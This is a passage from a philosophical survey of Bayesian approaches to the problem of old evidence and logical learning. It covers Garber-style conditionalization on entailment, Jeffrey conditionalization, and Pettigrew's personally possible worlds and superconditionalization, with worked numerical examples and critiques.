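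Let X now stand for this weaker claim, and let R be the claim that the strongest rival to H adequately explains E. Hartmann and Fitelson assume four things, which Kinney writes with E and the agent's background knowledge taken as given:

1. c(H | X & not-R) > c(H | not-X & not-R)
2. c(H | X & not-R) > c(H | not-X & R)
3. c(H | X & R) > c(H | not-X & R)
4. c(H | X & R) ≥ c(H | not-X & not-R)

Under the first and third conditions together, H is more credible if it explains E than if it does not, whether or not the rival also explains E. Under the second, H is more credible if only H explains E than if only the rival does. Under the fourth, H is at least as credible when both theories explain E as when neither does.

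These four conditions imply that c(H | X) > c(H). The agent's credence in H given X is an average of her credences in H in the two cases where H explains E, and her credence given not-X is an average over the two cases where it does not. The conditions ensure that neither credence in the first pair is below either credence in the second, and that at most one of these comparisons is a tie. The first average is therefore higher, as long as all four combinations have some credence. Howson notes that the argument does not require the agent to be certain of E, or to have any other particular credence in it.

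The fourth condition may look like a technicality, but without it the result can fail. The credences in H below are invented.

| | Rival explains E | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| H explains E | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| H does not | 0.1 | 0.4 |

These figures satisfy the first three conditions but violate the fourth, because 0.2 is less than 0.4. Suppose that E is either easy or hard to explain, so that the two theories tend to succeed or fail together. The rival has a 90% chance of explaining E if H does, and a 10% chance if H does not. Then c(H | X) is 0.23 and c(H | not-X) is 0.37. Discovering that H explains E would lower the agent's confidence in H, because it would strongly suggest that the rival explains E too.

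The fourth condition is reasonable when H and its rival are the only serious candidates. Whether both explain E or neither does, E gives no reason to prefer one to the other, and if neither does, both may be wrong. The condition is less secure if the rival was much better supported on other grounds and only its apparent failure to explain E counted against it. In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) later gave competition between theories a more central role, proposing that a hypothesis gains support when we become more confident that it is the only way to account for what we already know.

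### Credences one might have had without the evidence

Sprenger's own proposal, also from 2015, again uses credences in which E is uncertain. Kinney describes them as the credences of an imagined scientist who understands the theories and their bearing on observations well, but who reasons imperfectly and does not know all the empirical facts. Her credence in E given H can depend on whether H explains E.

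To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the scientist gives H a credence of 0.3 and X a credence of 0.25, and treats the two as independent. She gives E a credence of 0.95 if H is true and explains it, and 0.1 otherwise. Learning X alone would leave her credence in H at 0.3. Learning E alone would raise it to 0.57, and learning both would raise it to 0.80. Learning that H explains E therefore raises her credence in H only when she also knows that E is true, which fits how physicists talk about Mercury better than Garber's model does.

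However, it does not introduce a new way of changing credences. Suppose the agent's actual credences, now that she knows E, match the imagined ones conditional on E. Her credence in H should then rise from 0.57 to 0.80 when she learns X, and ordinary conditionalization on X gives this result. The imagined credences explain why X and H are positively correlated in her actual ones.

Howson objects that a subjective Bayesian cannot use counterfactual credences. On the subjective theory, a probability represents what a person actually believes, and the person in question believes E. De Finetti's rule for scoring forecasts also penalizes people, in expectation, for reporting a credence they do not have. Howson had defended the counterfactual approach in a book with Peter Urbach, but came to think that it combined two incompatible theories. He adds that E may be too closely connected to the rest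 of a person's knowledge to be removed on its own.

The charge of incoherence seems too strong. Someone who asks how probable E would have been on H is not reporting her credence in E, so the scoring rule does not apply to her answer. The entanglement is harder to answer. Van Fraassen raised a version of this problem about Mercury, and Sprenger does not say which of the facts astronomers learned along with the anomaly the scientist he describes is supposed to lack.

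### Is it the evidence that confirms?

Howson's wider complaint about all these proposals is the one he makes about Garber's, that the anomaly itself confirms relativity. It rests on an objective form of Bayesianism, in which a probability depends only on the information one puts to the right of the bar. To find out what the anomaly contributes, one simply leaves it out of that information. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and Bayes' theorem says that

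new odds on H = old odds on H × c(E | H) / c(E | not-H).

For Mercury the last fraction is enormous for anyone who already has the derivation, and the odds on relativity rise in proportion.

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) defends the same conclusion with a medical comparison. After seeing a positive blood test, a doctor still calculates the probability of disease from how often such tests come out positive, rather than setting the probability of the result to 1. The paper also warns that people who fit a theory to old evidence may overestimate how probable the theory makes that evidence.

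Howson accepts that the fraction is not enough by itself. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, and consider the hypothesis that the observed number of heads occurred and most of the Moon is green cheese. This hypothesis makes the result certain, whereas the hypothesis that the coin is normal makes that exact number of heads improbable. Yet nobody would take the tosses as evidence that the Moon is mostly green cheese, because the prior odds of that hypothesis were negligible. For relativity, Howson argues from the theory's simplicity and unity that its prior odds were not negligible, and says that with so large a fraction their exact value hardly matters.

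He also thinks the proposals are incoherent. What counts as a satisfactory explanation depends on standards in the agent's background knowledge. If H meets those standards, he says, the background knowledge entails X, and an agent who gives X a credence below 1 is in effect doubting a logical truth. But Hartmann and Fitelson already assume that their agent is not logically omniscient, so this is an objection to their model only if rational agents must be omniscient.

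Howson replies that logical omniscience is no more a problem for probability than for deductive logic. Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is a logical truth, and nobody proposes to weaken logic for that reason. The comparison works for the question of which credences fit together. But deductive logic doesn't specify how confident to be in an unproved theorem, or how to change one's other credences after learning that it is true. Howson himself says there is a pressing need to extend Bayesianism to mathematical conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote.

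### Explanations based on statistics

Kinney accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument but argues against extending it to explanations that are merely probable. In his main example, doctors know that a patient has lung cancer and discover that smoking explains lung cancer, in the sense that smokers are sufficiently likely to get it. Kinney says that whether this discovery should make them more confident that the patient smokes depends on the statistics linking smoking to cancer, and he considers three situations.

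If the doctors already had the statistics, these should have determined their confidence that the patient smokes, and adding that smoking explains cancer changes nothing. Kinney takes this idea from William Roche and Elliott Sober, who say that the statistics "screen off" the hypothesis from the claim that it explains the cancer. If the doctors have only just learned the statistics, their confidence may well rise, but it rises because of new evidence, so the case does not involve the problem of old evidence.

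In the remaining situation, nobody has any statistics. Two materials have been stored together only once, and the warehouse caught fire. Chemists later devise a theory on which the two are likely to ignite when close together. Here the explanation itself might raise confidence in the theory, but Kinney sees no justification for Hartmann and Fitelson's first condition. There are no other such fires to support the natural justification, which is that a true theory of such fires is more likely to explain this one. If the chemists appeal to what they know about similar materials, they are using statistics again.

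The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent can have all the data without having worked out what they imply. For example, a hospital may hold forty years of records that are enough to calculate the rate of cancer among smokers, even if nobody has done the calculation. The records screen off the explanation for someone who has drawn every consequence from them, but logical learning concerns people who have not. Kinney says that when scientists learn an explanation by statistical analysis, the connection is transparent to them and they feel no moment of surprise. That may be true once they have finished the analysis, but its result can still surprise them.

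The warehouse case is harder for Hartmann and Fitelson. They could say that a theory on which the fire was likely deserves more credit for the fire than a theory on which it was a freak accident. This reply is plausible, but it relies on the kind of imagined credence in E that Sprenger uses, and Kinney raises similar doubts about Sprenger's argument. The problem doesn't affect Einstein's case, because the derivation there is deductive.

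### Redistributing credence over a partition

In all the proposals so far, the agent conditionalizes on X. Jeffrey had long thought that conditionalization was only one way to learn from experience, and he later applied a more general rule to explanations.

The rule is called probability kinematics, or Jeffrey conditionalization. Jeffrey illustrates it with a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. You know the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you start with credence 0.5 in each. When you hear the voice, you become 90% confident it is Gielgud, but you cannot put into words what about the sound made you think so. You have no sentence to conditionalize on, and you are still uncertain who the reader is.

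What you can do is redistribute your credence over the two possibilities and let your other opinions follow. If the possibilities are E₁ to Eₙ, exactly one of which is true (a partition), your new credence in any claim A is

new c(A) = new c(E₁) × old c(A | E₁) + … + new c(Eₙ) × old c(A | Eₙ).

Let A be the claim that the reader loved Vivien Leigh, and suppose your credence in A is 0.9 if the reader is Olivier and 0.1 if he is Gielgud. Your credence in A starts at 0.5. After you hear the voice, your credence is 0.1 that he is Olivier and 0.9 that he is Gielgud, so your credence in A falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

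Jeffrey shows that this formula is correct exactly when the experience leaves the credences conditional on each possibility unchanged. Conditionalization is the special case in which one possibility gets all the credence. The formula doesn't determine how much credence each possibility should get. You supply those numbers, such as the 0.9 here, and use the formula to calculate your other credences.

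### Inserting the explanation before the evidence

Jeffrey treats the new explanation of old evidence as a second episode of learning, alongside the observation, in *Probability reparation* (1995) and the 1991 postscript it expands. *Subjective Probability* (Fitelson 2005), a review of Jeffrey's last book, describes the account. The agent learns the evidence E in an empirical update and learns that the hypothesis H entails E in a logical update. Jeffrey constrains the two updates so that H is more probable after both than before either.

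The table shows a simple version, with invented numbers. It needs no separate sentence for the entailment.

| Case | Before either discovery | Observation only | Explanation only | Explanation, then observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and E | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| H and not-E | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not-H and E | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| not-H and not-E | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |

Historically, the observation came first. The agent conditionalizes on E, which raises her credence in H from 0.3 to 0.06/0.13, or about 0.46. Then she discovers that H entails E. This rules out the case in which H is true and E is false, but that case already has credence 0, so the discovery seems to leave her credence in H unchanged.

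The remedy is to apply the explanation to the credences in the first column, where it removes all credence from "H and not-E". Finding out what H implies about Mercury, without knowing whether the implication is correct, is normally no reason to change one's mind about H. So the agent moves the 0.24 to "H and E" and keeps her credence in H at 0.3. This is probability kinematics over a partition with three members, "H and E", "H and not-E", and "not-H". Within "not-H", the credences in E and not-E stay in the ratio of 1 to 9. She then conditionalizes on E again, so the explanation has raised her credence in H from 0.46 to 0.30/0.37, or about 0.81.

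The result depends heavily on where the 0.24 goes. If the agent had conditionalized on "not-H or E" instead, she would have removed the 0.24 and scaled up her credences in the other three cases proportionally. Her credence in H would have fallen to about 0.08, and the observation would then have raised it to 0.46. The explanation would have had no effect on her final credence, and the problem of old evidence would have returned. The assumption that the explanation by itself does not change c(H) plays much the same role as Jeffrey's earlier condition that H should not become more doubtful when an agent learns that it has some implication. The acupuncture theory would violate both.

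*Old Evidence and New Explanation* (Wagner 1997) extends the method in two ways. The agent need not be certain of E, and H need only make E sufficiently more probable than not-H does. In the table, suppose the explanation raises the probability of E given H from 0.2 to 0.9 instead of to 1. "H and E" then gets 0.27 instead of 0.30 in the "Explanation only" column, and the observation brings the credence in H to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79.

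When evidence is uncertain, there is more than one way to repeat the observation. Suppose it originally raised the agent's credence in E from 0.13 to only 0.95. After the explanation, her credence in E starts from 0.37, so she could raise it to 0.95 again, or she could give the observation the same weight as before. Wagner, in *Old Evidence and New Explanation III*, emphasizes the Bayes factor, the number by which an observation multiplies the odds on E, and a related uniformity principle. The principle is naturally read as requiring the same observation to have the same Bayes factor wherever it comes in the sequence. Here the factor is about 127. Applying it after the explanation raises her credence in E to about 0.99 and her credence in H to 0.80, compared with 0.45 for H without the explanation.

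Fitelson doubts that any of this is necessary. He says that someone might need Jeffrey's rule if she learns something without becoming certain of it, or if she has no sentence that expresses what she learned. In the standard problem the agent is certain of E, and Garber has shown how to add a sentence for the entailment. So Fitelson thinks Garber's simpler method is enough.

Wagner's work answers part of this, since it covers evidence that never became certain. The two methods also require different information. Garber's method needs the agent's credence in H given X from before the discovery, which she may not have. Jeffrey's later method instead needs credences from before she knew E, which nobody may have had in the case of Mercury.

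With only a few cases, the two methods can give the same number. An agent might be certain of E and have credence 0.46 in H. If she had thought X five times as likely given H as given not-H, conditionalizing on X would also raise her credence in H to 0.81. But Garber's model doesn't require her to have thought X five times as likely given H.

Wagner shows that the agreement breaks down when a hypothesis bears on a countable family of pieces of evidence (possibly infinite, but with members that can be numbered). No approach of Garber's type can then reproduce all the results of the generalized method. This may be because conditionalizing on X can never multiply a credence by more than 1/c(X), whereas a redistribution over infinitely many cases may need multipliers with no upper bound. The tradition that began with Garber therefore contains two update rules that can require different credences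 after the same discovery.

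## Ruling out impossible worlds

On Garber's account, an agent discovers an entailment by becoming certain of a sentence she already had an opinion about. Hacking began instead with the betting argument for probabilism and asked when a loss is sure. In a Dutch book, the agent loses money in every world under consideration, which in the standard argument means every logically possible world. If worlds where a theorem is false are also included, a bet against the theorem wins in some of them, so the loss is no longer sure.

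### Which worlds count

Pettigrew, who extended Hacking's idea from fixed credences to changes of credence, notes that the Dutch book and accuracy arguments have the same structure. Each assumes that it is irrational to choose an option when some alternative is better in every world that counts. If only the actual world counted, anyone who backed a losing horse would be irrational. Counting every metaphysically possible world, meaning every way things could really have been, is still too strict a standard. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so there is no such world in which Ella Baker mentored Carmichael but not Ture. Yet someone who does not know that he changed his name could reasonably bet as if there were one. Similarly, someone who has not seen a proof that there are infinitely many primes may not have excluded a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and there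 are only finitely many.

In each of these cases, only a better-informed observer can see that the agent has chosen badly. Hacking and Pettigrew conclude that the arguments should count the worlds she has not yet ruled out, called her personally possible worlds. People rule out worlds in many ways. Seeing a goat in front of you rules out the worlds where there isn't one, and completing a truth table can rule out the worlds where a formula is false.

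A personally possible world makes every sentence the agent has an opinion about either true or false, but it need not respect logic. For example, "A or B" can be false in a world where A is true. Pettigrew takes no position on what sort of thing such a world is, and it can be treated mathematically as a list of truth values.

Hacking and Pettigrew differ slightly on what it takes to rule something out. According to Skipper and Bjerring, Hacking counts a claim as personally possible unless the agent knows that it is false. Pettigrew asks only whether the agent's experience or thinking has excluded a world. He says little about when this happens because, he says, Bayesians seldom explain how agents get their evidence either.

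### Credences as weighted averages

With these worlds in place of the logically possible ones, the two arguments support a weaker norm, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism. It must be possible to give each personally possible world a weight, with no weight below 0 and all of them summing to 1, so that for every sentence X the agent has an opinion about,

c(X) = the total weight of the worlds where X is true.

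In other words, her credences must be a weighted average of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) at the worlds she has not ruled out. De Finetti proved that credences are open to a Dutch book across a set of worlds exactly when no such weights exist. Predd and colleagues later proved that credences are accuracy-dominated under the same condition. Their result covers a large class of inaccuracy measures, including squared error, on which each credence has lower expected inaccuracy than any alternative when the expectation is calculated using that credence.

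In Pettigrew's example, an agent has credences in A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but at first she doesn't notice this, so she has eight personally possible worlds.

| World | A | B | C | Once she learns that C is "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | remains |
| 2 | true | true | false | ruled out |
| 3 | true | false | true | remains |
| 4 | true | false | false | ruled out |
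| 5 | false | true | true | remains |
| 6 | false | true | false | ruled out |
| 7 | false | false | true | ruled out |
| 8 | false | false | false | remains |

The ordinary axioms of probability come to constrain her credences gradually, as she learns how her sentences are related. While all eight worlds remain, the norm allows her any three credences between 0 and 1. Once she has ruled out four worlds, her credence in C must be at least the larger of her credences in A and B, and at most their sum. If she later learns that A and B cannot both be true, she rules out world 1 as well, and her credence in C must equal that sum.

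### Learning with and without a sentence

Pettigrew distinguishes two ways of learning. In the first, an agent becomes certain of a sentence she already had a credence in, as when a tutor tells a student that an instance of Peirce's law is true, or when Garber's physicist becomes certain of X, the sentence "H entails E". The usual arguments for conditionalization apply to this case. In the second, she rules out worlds directly. When the agent in the table grasps that C is "A or B", worlds 1, 3, 5 and 8 remain, and none of her three sentences is true in exactly those worlds.

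Not all logical learning can be modeled as ruling out worlds directly. In the Mercury case, ruling out the world where relativity (H) is true and the anomaly (E) is absent changes nothing for a physicist who is already certain of E, so the model still needs Garber's separate sentence for the entailment.

The model also needs direct elimination. If the physicist has a credence in X but does not understand what X means, then to understand it she has to rule out the world where H and X are true and E is false. No sentence she has an opinion about is false in that world and true in all the others. Adding a fourth sentence to deny that combination would not help, because she would then have sixteen worlds instead of eight and would first have to learn how the new sentence is related to the other three. Garber simply required credences to respect modus ponens. On Pettigrew's account, the requirement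 applies to an agent once she understands the word "entails".

### The rule for updating

Pettigrew's rule for both ways of learning is superconditionalization. Like the Dutch book argument for conditionalization, it assesses a plan. The agent divides her personally possible worlds into groups E₁ to Eₖ, expects to learn which group contains the actual world, and plans a set of credences for each result. The plan satisfies the rule if there is a single set of weights that yields her present credences in the way Personal Probabilism requires and also yields the planned ones. For every group Eᵢ with some weight,

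planned credence in X on learning Eᵢ = (weight of the worlds in Eᵢ where X is true) / (weight of all the worlds in Eᵢ).

The agent drops the worlds she has ruled out and scales up her credences in the rest by the same factor. If she already has credences in a sentence true in exactly the worlds of Eᵢ, and in its conjunctions with her other sentences, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

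In Pettigrew's example, the agent knows that C is "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. She is about to find out whether A and B are both true. Her credences already determine the weight of each world. World 1, where A and B are both true, must have weight 1/4 + 2/3 − 3/4 = 1/6, and the other weights follow from this one.

| World | Weight before | Weight after learning "not both" |
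|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/12 | 0 |
| A only | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| B only | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| neither | 3/12 | 3/10 |

If she learns that A and B are both true, her credences in A, B and C all become 1. If she learns that they are not both true, her credences become 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in C.

Pettigrew proves that an agent's present credences and her plan are together open to a Dutch book across her personally possible worlds exactly when they violate superconditionalization. To illustrate with bets that are not Pettigrew's own, suppose she plans to move to 1/5 in A, 1/2 in B and 7/10 in C on learning "not both". These credences are coherent, but the rule gives different ones.

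At her present credences she sells a $24 ticket on C (one that pays $24 if C is true) for $18, sells a $6 ticket on A for $1.50, and buys a $24 ticket on B for $16, which puts her $3.50 ahead. If A and B are both true, she pays out $30 and collects $24, which leaves her $2.50 down. If they are not both true, she follows her plan and buys a $30 ticket on A for $6, which also leaves her $2.50 down. The payouts then cancel out. If only A is true, she pays and collects $30; if only B is true, she pays and collects $24; and if neither is true, no money changes hands.

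The general proof lists the present and planned credences together and treats the list as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each world also corresponds to a point in this space. If the plan obeys the rule, the agent's point is a weighted average of the worlds' points. If it doesn't, a flat surface separates her point from all of theirs, and the coefficients of that surface give the stakes for the bets.

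The accuracy theorem has the same form. The agent's total inaccuracy in a world is the inaccuracy of her present credences plus that of the credences she would adopt if that world were actual. She violates the rule if and only if some other combination of credences and plan has a lower total in every personally possible world. Other arguments for conditionalization, which compare plans by their expected accuracy, do not apply here because the agent may have no credences in individual worlds from which to calculate an expectation.

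Pettigrew's two arguments assess each planned response only in the worlds the agent would still consider possible. Staffel and De Bona give versions that also count the worlds she would have ruled out, which matters if she has become certain of something false.

### A truth table, one row at a time

The student checking Peirce's law can follow the same rule. Let p and q, the two letters in the law, stand for ordinary claims, such as "my train is late" and "it is raining." Suppose she considers all four combinations of truth values equally likely, and within each she is 80% confident of the law. She then has eight worlds, and each of the four where the law is false has a weight of 0.05. Working out a row of the truth table rules out the world where p and q have that row's values and the law is false.

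| Rows completed | Credence in the law | Credence in p |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| p true, q true | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| and p true, q false | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| and p false, q true | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| and p false, q false | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Her confidence in the law rises steadily, as it should. But her confidence that the train is late falls to 0.44 and then recovers, even though a row of a truth table provides no evidence about whether the train is late. This happens because each of the first two steps removes weight only from worlds where p is true.

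In Pettigrew's framework, the student's credence in p stays at 0.50 throughout if each world also includes the result of every row of the table and she treats those results as independent of whether p and q are true. This amounts to adding sentences about the table, much as Garber added sentences about entailment. But the rule doesn't specify which set of worlds she should use, and her intermediate credences depend on that choice.

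### How much the rule leaves open

Pettigrew's example with A, B and C has a unique answer because the agent's three credences determine the weights of all four worlds. If she has not yet noticed that C is "A or B", her credences usually fit many different sets of weights, which may lead to very different conclusions.

Suppose she has credence 1/2 in each sentence and has not ruled out any of the eight worlds. She then learns that C is "A or B". The following calculation is not Pettigrew's. All four sets of weights produce her starting credences.

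| Weights before she learns it | Credences in A, B and C afterward |
|---|---|
| 1/2 each on worlds 1 and 8 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1/2 each on worlds 3 and 6 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1/2 each on worlds 4 and 5 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1/4 each on worlds 1, 4, 6 and 7 | 1, 1, 1 |

She may therefore keep her credences as they are, become certain that A is true and B false, become certain of the reverse, or become certain of all three. No bookmaker could guarantee a profit from any of these plans. The rule is even more permissive if worlds 2 and 7 have weight 1/2 each. None of the surviving worlds then has any weight, so the formula would divide by zero and superconditionalization places no constraint on her new credences. She need only satisfy Personal Probabilism, which requires them to fit the four remaining worlds.

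Other starting credences restrict the change more. If she has credence 0.9 in each of the three sentences, her credence in C cannot fall below 0.9 when she learns what C is, but under Personal Probabilism alone it could fall to 0.

The freedom would disappear if she had a credence in each of the eight worlds. She would then need an opinion about combinations such as "A and B are true but C is false" before noticing how the sentences are related. Garber's physicist similarly needs a credence in "H and X" before she sees the derivation. Pettigrew's rule has the advantage of applying even when the agent lacks these finer opinions, but then it may not tell her how confident to be.

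### Could anyone break these norms?

A more basic worry is that norms based on what an agent considers possible may require nothing of her. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, raises this worry about a proposal by Robbie Williams, who replaces logically possible worlds with worlds that might be actual in the agent's view. Suppose a student has followed a correct proof of a theorem and is certain of its premises, but still doubts the conclusion. The norm requires her to be certain only of what must be true in her view. Since she thinks the conclusion might be false, the norm does not require her to be certain of it.

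The same move seems to excuse credences that don't add up. Imagine someone with credence 1/2 in rain tomorrow, 1/2 in snow and 3/4 in "rain or snow". If rain and snow exclude each other, the last number should be 1. But an observer can always say that this person thinks it might both rain and snow, which makes the numbers coherent. Dogramaci thinks it is never right to call people irrational when crediting them with one more possibility would excuse them at no cost. (Dogramaci prefers to tie the norms to what a person is in a position to know.)

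Pettigrew replies that this confuses two claims. Even if there is no sentence that everybody must be certain of, some people may still have to be certain of some sentences. His example is his own attitude to "if (if p then q), then (if not-q then not-p)". He has derived it in several proof systems and taught it many times, so he has ruled out every world where it is false. Usually this would also make him certain of the formula. But excluding worlds and setting credences are separate mental processes, and a malfunction could leave him with a credence of 0.5, which would violate the norm.

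This reply works only if we can tell which worlds a person has ruled out without looking at her credences. Williams suggested to Dogramaci that the logic a person accepts might settle this, but then anyone who accepts classical logic and the axioms of arithmetic would have to be confident of Fermat's last theorem. Pettigrew can avoid that result by appealing to the reasoning a person has actually done. He sketches a view on which a reliable process such as deduction excludes every world where its conclusion is false. On that view, the student who followed the proof has excluded those worlds and should be certain of the conclusion. But Pettigrew doesn't commit to this view, and without something like it Dogramaci's objection remains serious.

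Staffel and De Bona take the objection seriously for credences at a single time but think it is much weaker for changes in credence. If the person with the odd weather forecast learns that it is snowing, her credence in snow must go to 1, and her credence in "rain or snow" must be at least 0.5. If her credence in "rain or snow" drops to 0.25, she has broken the rule.

Crediting her with extra possibilities does not make her later opinions reasonable. Worlds where "rain or snow" is false had a total weight of only 0.25. Even if it snows in all of them, they make up no more than half of the 0.5 assigned to snow. This holds however strange her worlds are, even if she doesn't know what "or" means. A defender would have to say that her original credences were different, or that she learned more than that it was snowing. Staffel and De Bona find it implausible to reinterpret a person's earlier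 opinions just to make her later ones look reasonable. They add that norms nobody could break would not even usefully describe how people think, because they would predict nothing.

The example shows that the rule constrains credences, but only loosely, since any credence in "rain or snow" from 0.5 to 1 would be acceptable. The example also concerns someone who learns a sentence she already had a credence in. By contrast, the agent with credence 1/2 in A, B and C rules out worlds directly, and she can move to any credences that fit her remaining worlds. Dogramaci's worry is therefore more pressing for this kind of learning, which superconditionalization was meant to cover.

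### When failing to reason is irrational

The norms only concern worlds that a person hasn't ruled out, so they might seem to reward laziness. Someone who never thinks anything through rules out no worlds and can have almost any credences she likes. Skipper and Bjerring similarly complain that, on Hacking's view, no inconsistency is so obvious that an agent has to notice it.

Hacking's answer, which Pettigrew develops, uses I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information. Suppose a person must make a decision on Wednesday and can receive some free information on Tuesday. The theorem implies that on Monday she should expect to decide at least as well with the information as without it, because she can ignore it and choose what she would have chosen anyway. If the information might change her choice, she should expect to do better.

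Reasoning takes time and effort, so on Pettigrew's view an agent ought to reason when she expects the improvement in her decisions to be worth more than that time and effort. Suppose the agent in Savage's case wins $100 for naming a remote digit of π and has credence 1/10 in each value. A guess is worth $10 to her, and the right answer is worth $100, so she should compute the digit if doing so costs less than $90. If it costs more, she should guess, and she isn't irrational for being unsure.

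The same test explains why some logical ignorance seems worse than others. Seeing that "neither A nor B" implies "not A" takes almost no effort, so a competent adult has little excuse for doubting it. A lecturer who has derived De Morgan's laws a hundred times has less excuse for doubting them than a student who has just learned about truth tables. Pettigrew does not need to draw a general line between obvious and subtle truths, since the effort required can differ from person to person.

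The theorem also has a version for accuracy, in which a person expects information to make her credences more accurate whenever it might change them. This gives her a reason to think about questions that will never affect her decisions, although one has to decide how much effort a gain in accuracy is worth. An ideal reasoner who could reason without effort would have to be logically omniscient. Pettigrew adds that she need not know every empirical fact, because observation would still take effort. But if observation took no effort either, the same argument would require her to know everything she could observe.

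Pettigrew extends the theorem to agents whose credences fit several sets of weights, and says that such an agent must reason if doing so is worth the effort on all of them. This makes the obligation weaker than it first appears. Take the agent with credence 1/2 in A, B and C again. If her weights are on worlds 1 and 8, learning that C is "A or B" changes nothing, so she expects to gain nothing from it. She therefore has no duty to look at the form of C if doing so takes any effort, even if a glance would be enough. The test works much better for a sentence she already has a credence in. If she has credence 0.8 in a theorem, every set of weights gives the theorem 0.8, so she expects to gain accuracy by checking it on every set.

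### Counting steps of reasoning

Pettigrew considers whether his norm brings omniscience back in a new form. It requires an agent to be certain of anything true in all of her personally possible worlds, and she might fail to notice that a sentence is true in all of them. He replies that she can't fail to notice, because her own thinking must have ruled out the worlds where the sentence was false.

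This seems too quick when she has ruled out worlds in stages. Suppose that on Monday she rules out the worlds where A is true and B is false, on Tuesday those where B is true and C is false, and so on through a hundred sentences. No world then remains where A is true and the last sentence is false. The norm therefore requires her to be at least as confident in the last sentence as in A, even though she may have noticed each elimination without ever putting them together.

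Skipper and Bjerring give a general argument that we cannot describe an ordinary reasoner by allowing impossible worlds but excluding those that break a simple logical rule. If a world makes A true but not some distant consequence of A, it must break at least one simple step in the derivation that connects them. Excluding every world that breaks a simple step therefore excludes every world that is not closed under logical consequence, which makes the agent logically omniscient again.

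Their own solution limits what an agent can do next instead of limiting her present worlds. They pick a set of inference rules, such as modus ponens, and a number n of steps she can perform. An impossible world may be any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences. When she reasons, she adds sentences to such worlds that follow from their contents in at most n steps. Each enlarged world keeps the probability of the original.

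They prove that if B follows from A in n steps, an agent with credence x in A can reach a credence of at least x in B in n steps of reasoning. For example, somebody who is 70% confident of rain can become at least 70% confident of "rain or snow" in one step. She can also become certain, in n steps, of any sentence with an n-step proof. But what she can reach in two steps may be out of reach in one, so being able to take simple steps doesn't make her omniscient.

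The model describes what an agent can infer, not what she should infer. Skipper and Bjerring think a formal theory need not specify which inferences people should make, just as it need not specify which evidence they should gather. Pettigrew considers the two projects complementary because theirs explains how an agent learns a logical truth and his explains how she should then update her credences.

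Adding sentences to worlds is itself a way of changing credences, and it can give different results from eliminating worlds, so the two methods are less complementary than they may seem. In the truth-table example, suppose that the four worlds with weight 0.05 leave the law out instead of making it false, and that the student can infer the law from the values of p and q in a row. Each row she completes adds the law to one of these worlds, so her credence in the law rises from 0.80 to 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1, while her credence in p stays at 0.50. This is more sensible than the result of elimination with the same number of worlds, where her credence in p moved away from 0.50 and then returned.

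Skipper and Bjerring's definitions give their method a serious drawback of its own, which they do not discuss. An enlarged world keeps every sentence that the original made true, so reasoning can raise credences but never lower them. An agent with credence 0.2 in the negation of a theorem keeps that credence even after she proves the theorem and becomes certain of it. To lower it, she would have to eliminate the worlds that now contain both the theorem and its negation. A full account of logical learning probably needs both enlargement and elimination, and would have to specify when to use each.

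### Is anything impossible in the agent's mind?

Schwarz (2026) rejects impossible worlds altogether, arguing that "credence" is a theoretical term and that we don't simply observe people having credences below 1 in necessary truths. We observe people saying they don't know the twelfth digit of π, or making foolish moves at chess. Some of these cases involve ignorance about words. Someone who doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means may say she doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces, but she is missing an ordinary fact about English.

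Schwarz accepts that this does not explain the harder cases, and gives the example of teaching a ten-year-old why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. None of these steps was new to the child.

The chess player who overlooks a checkmate is in the same position. Schwarz asks what an impossible world in which the move is safe would be like. If the opponent's bishop cannot reach the crucial square there, the world conflicts with something the player knows. The same is true if any other step of the mate fails there.

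Pettigrew could reply that in this world the bishop can reach the square, every other step holds too, and the move is still safe. Nobody can picture such a situation, but a list of truth values only has to represent how the player would bet, and she would bet both that the bishop can move there and that she is safe. This is a reasonable defence of using these worlds as a way to record her bets. It does not explain why she changes her bets after her friend's explanation, which tells her nothing new, and Pettigrew's account does not address that question.

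Schwarz does not think fragmentation models, the main alternative, do much better. These models, which go back to David Lewis, divide a person's information into separate stores that she may fail to combine. But a chess player can typically combine two or three relevant facts and act on them, and goes wrong only when there are seven or eight. Skipper and Bjerring's limit on steps fits this pattern more closely, since combining more facts takes more steps. However, their worlds are sets of sentences, and Schwarz would prefer a model that doesn't assume people store information as sentences. A player might miss the mate because her knowledge of the position is in a format that is hard to search, and counting inferences would not reveal that.

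## Changing credences by reasoning, without new evidence

The chess player whose friend walks her through a checkmate learns no new fact about the board, but she ought to bet differently afterward. Garber would say she has learned a sentence about what follows from the position, and Pettigrew would say she has learned that she can exclude a set of worlds. On the third view, she has reasoned from the evidence she already had and gained no more, so a rule for responding to evidence is the wrong kind of rule for revising her credences in this case.

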